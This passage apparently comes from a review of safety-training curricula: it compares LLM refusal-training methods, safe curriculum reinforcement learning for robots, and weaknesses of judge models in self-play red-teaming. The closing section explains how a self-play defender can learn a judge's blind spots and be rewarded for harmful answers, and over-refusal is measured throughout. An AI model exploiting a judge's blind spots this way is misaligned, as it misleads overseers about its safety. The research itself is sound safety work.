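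These results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues, partly because Self-Mined Hardness changes which examples the model sees, while Staged-Competence changes their order. Staged-Competence still devotes its last stage to the hardest examples.

The two studies also started with different kinds of models. Gupta and colleagues used models that had already been through safety training, and most prompts in their easier half had produced at most three harmful answers in 64, so the models had little to learn from them. The models used by Kumar and colleagues initially gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of the test requests, so they could learn even from easy pairs. Every pair also included a safe answer, so the model never had to find one for the hardest prompts by itself. Neither team tried both approaches on the same model and data, which would show whether an easy start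 helps a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

Staged-Competence kept over-refusal at 1.1% or less, far below the rates in the other study. But Kumar and colleagues measured it on XSTest, a set of short, harmless questions that sound dangerous, rather than on harmless prompts written to look like attacks. Standard DPO also scored close to zero on XSTest, so the test was unlikely to reveal the problem that Gupta and colleagues found.

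Types of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. For these scarce types, harmful responses fell from 29.7% with standard DPO to 7.5% with Staged-Competence. For the more common types, they fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. The drop was larger in percentage points for the scarce types, but both rates fell by about three-quarters. Staged-Competence therefore made responses safer for both groups but did not close the gap between them.

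### Keeping a robot safe while it learns

A robot's curriculum can be dangerous during training as well as afterwards. In *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) observe that ordinary curriculum generators consider rewards but ignore safety costs. One such generator, CURROT, picks the tasks closest to the final tasks from those on which the agent already earns enough reward.

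In a simulated maze, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach goals along the top, with a hazardous area on the direct route. CURROT moves the practice goals along that route, which places many of them in the hazardous area. The agent then learns either to cross the area or to avoid it and fail the task.

Koprulu and colleagues' safe curriculum generator (SCG) adds a limit on safety cost. It first favours tasks with low costs until the median cost is below a threshold, then favours tasks with high rewards. Finally, it moves towards the target tasks while requiring an adequate reward and a low cost on each one. In the maze, this leads the practice goals around the hazard.

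They measured violations during training by adding up, over all training episodes,

max(0, average cost − limit),

so a safe period can't cancel out an earlier violation. The limit was zero in every experiment. All the methods used the same learning algorithm, which already penalises violations through a Lagrange multiplier, so any differences came from the choice of tasks.

| Environment | Task | SCG's result |
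|---|---|---|
| Safety-maze | Reach a goal past a hazardous area | Zero cost and the highest success rate; fewer violations than CURROT, which also solved it |
| Safety-goal | Drive a simulated car around hazards using distance sensors | Zero cost and the highest success rate; fewest violations among methods that solved it |
| Safety-push | Push a box to a goal, with hazards in the middle and a dead end | Zero cost and the highest success rate; fewest violations among methods that solved it |

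(These are medians over ten runs in the maze and five in each of the others.)

A method could cause few violations and still perform poorly. Training directly on the target tasks caused the fewest violations in the maze, but the agent often failed to reach the goal, perhaps because it had become too cautious, like a language model that refuses everything. Two simpler ways of making CURROT safer, subtracting the cost from the reward or considering cost alone, also kept violations low in the maze, but agents trained with them learned less reliably.

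The early emphasis on safety affected the final behaviour too. When Koprulu and colleagues skipped the first phase in safety-push, several runs ended with unsafe agents. Skipping the first two phases caused the most violations and lowered the final success rate.

In safety-goal, the car trained with SCG still failed at some goals just beyond the hazards. SCG also gives no guarantee about the number of violations, and it may need several rounds to find safe tasks if the initial ones are dangerous. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) generates training scenarios in a sequence meant to strengthen such guarantees.

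*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) reverses the order, starting with loose constraints and gradually tightening them. That may suit a simulator, or a language model learning to reason within a token limit, where early violations do no damage, but there is more reason to start safely with a physical robot.

### What the judges and seed prompts leave out

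In all of these curricula, people supply the requests or tasks the model starts from, and the standard for what counts as safe comes from outside the model.

| Method | Supplied requests or tasks | What decides whether the result is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 26,000 seed prompts, half of them harmless | WildGuard, a judge model |
| Safety Self-Play | 5,000 harmful goals | A language model applying written usage rules |
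| Self-Mined Hardness | 5,000 disguised harmful requests and up to 3,000 look-alikes | A majority of three judge models |
| Staged-Competence | 10,931 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer | GPT-4o-mini |
| SCG | Target tasks and a set of starting tasks | A cost function in the simulator |

In a self-play system, the model can learn the judge's blind spots. If the judge passes a harmful answer as safe, the defender is rewarded for giving it and the attacker gains nothing by provoking it. Self-play then leaves the weakness unexposed, as it did with KataGo's weakness against ring-shaped groups of stones in Go.

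Judging errors do more damage on hard prompts, just as lucky answers do on hard mathematics problems. If a judge misses 10% of harmful answers, about 47% of the answers it labels safe would be harmful on a prompt where 90% of answers are harmful. On a prompt where 10% are harmful, the figure would be about 1%. Using three judges, as Gupta and colleagues did, reduces this risk if the judges make different mistakes.

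Such errors occur in practice. Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with human annotators on 200 responses. The model missed 13 of the 112 that people considered unsafe, and wrongly flagged only one safe response. *Reliable to Expressive*, by Lim, Choi and Kim, cites evidence that changes of style alone can shift a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains aren't just an effect of its judge, WildGuard. Attack success also fell when they measured it with judges not used in training. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with a newer judge, Qwen3Guard, further improved 8 of 11 safety measures, which suggests that WildGuard had missed some failures.

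Human-labelled data also has gaps. In one public safety dataset, GPT-4o-mini rated 82% of the preferred answers as unsafe. Annotators had marked the safer of two answers as preferred even when both were harmful. In another dataset, 87% of the rejected answers were safe, since "rejected" often meant less helpful. Kumar and colleagues kept only 12% of the original pairs after filtering.

The seed prompts also limit what self-play can find. An attacker that rewrites a harmful request while keeping its intent is unlikely to produce a new category of harm, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the initial goals limit the variety of SSP's attacks. A judge that applies written rules will also miss any harm the rules don't cover. The seeds don't cover honesty. The language-model systems train on harmful requests and, in some cases, harmless requests that resemble them, so a model gets no specific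 practice in admitting that it doesn't know an answer.
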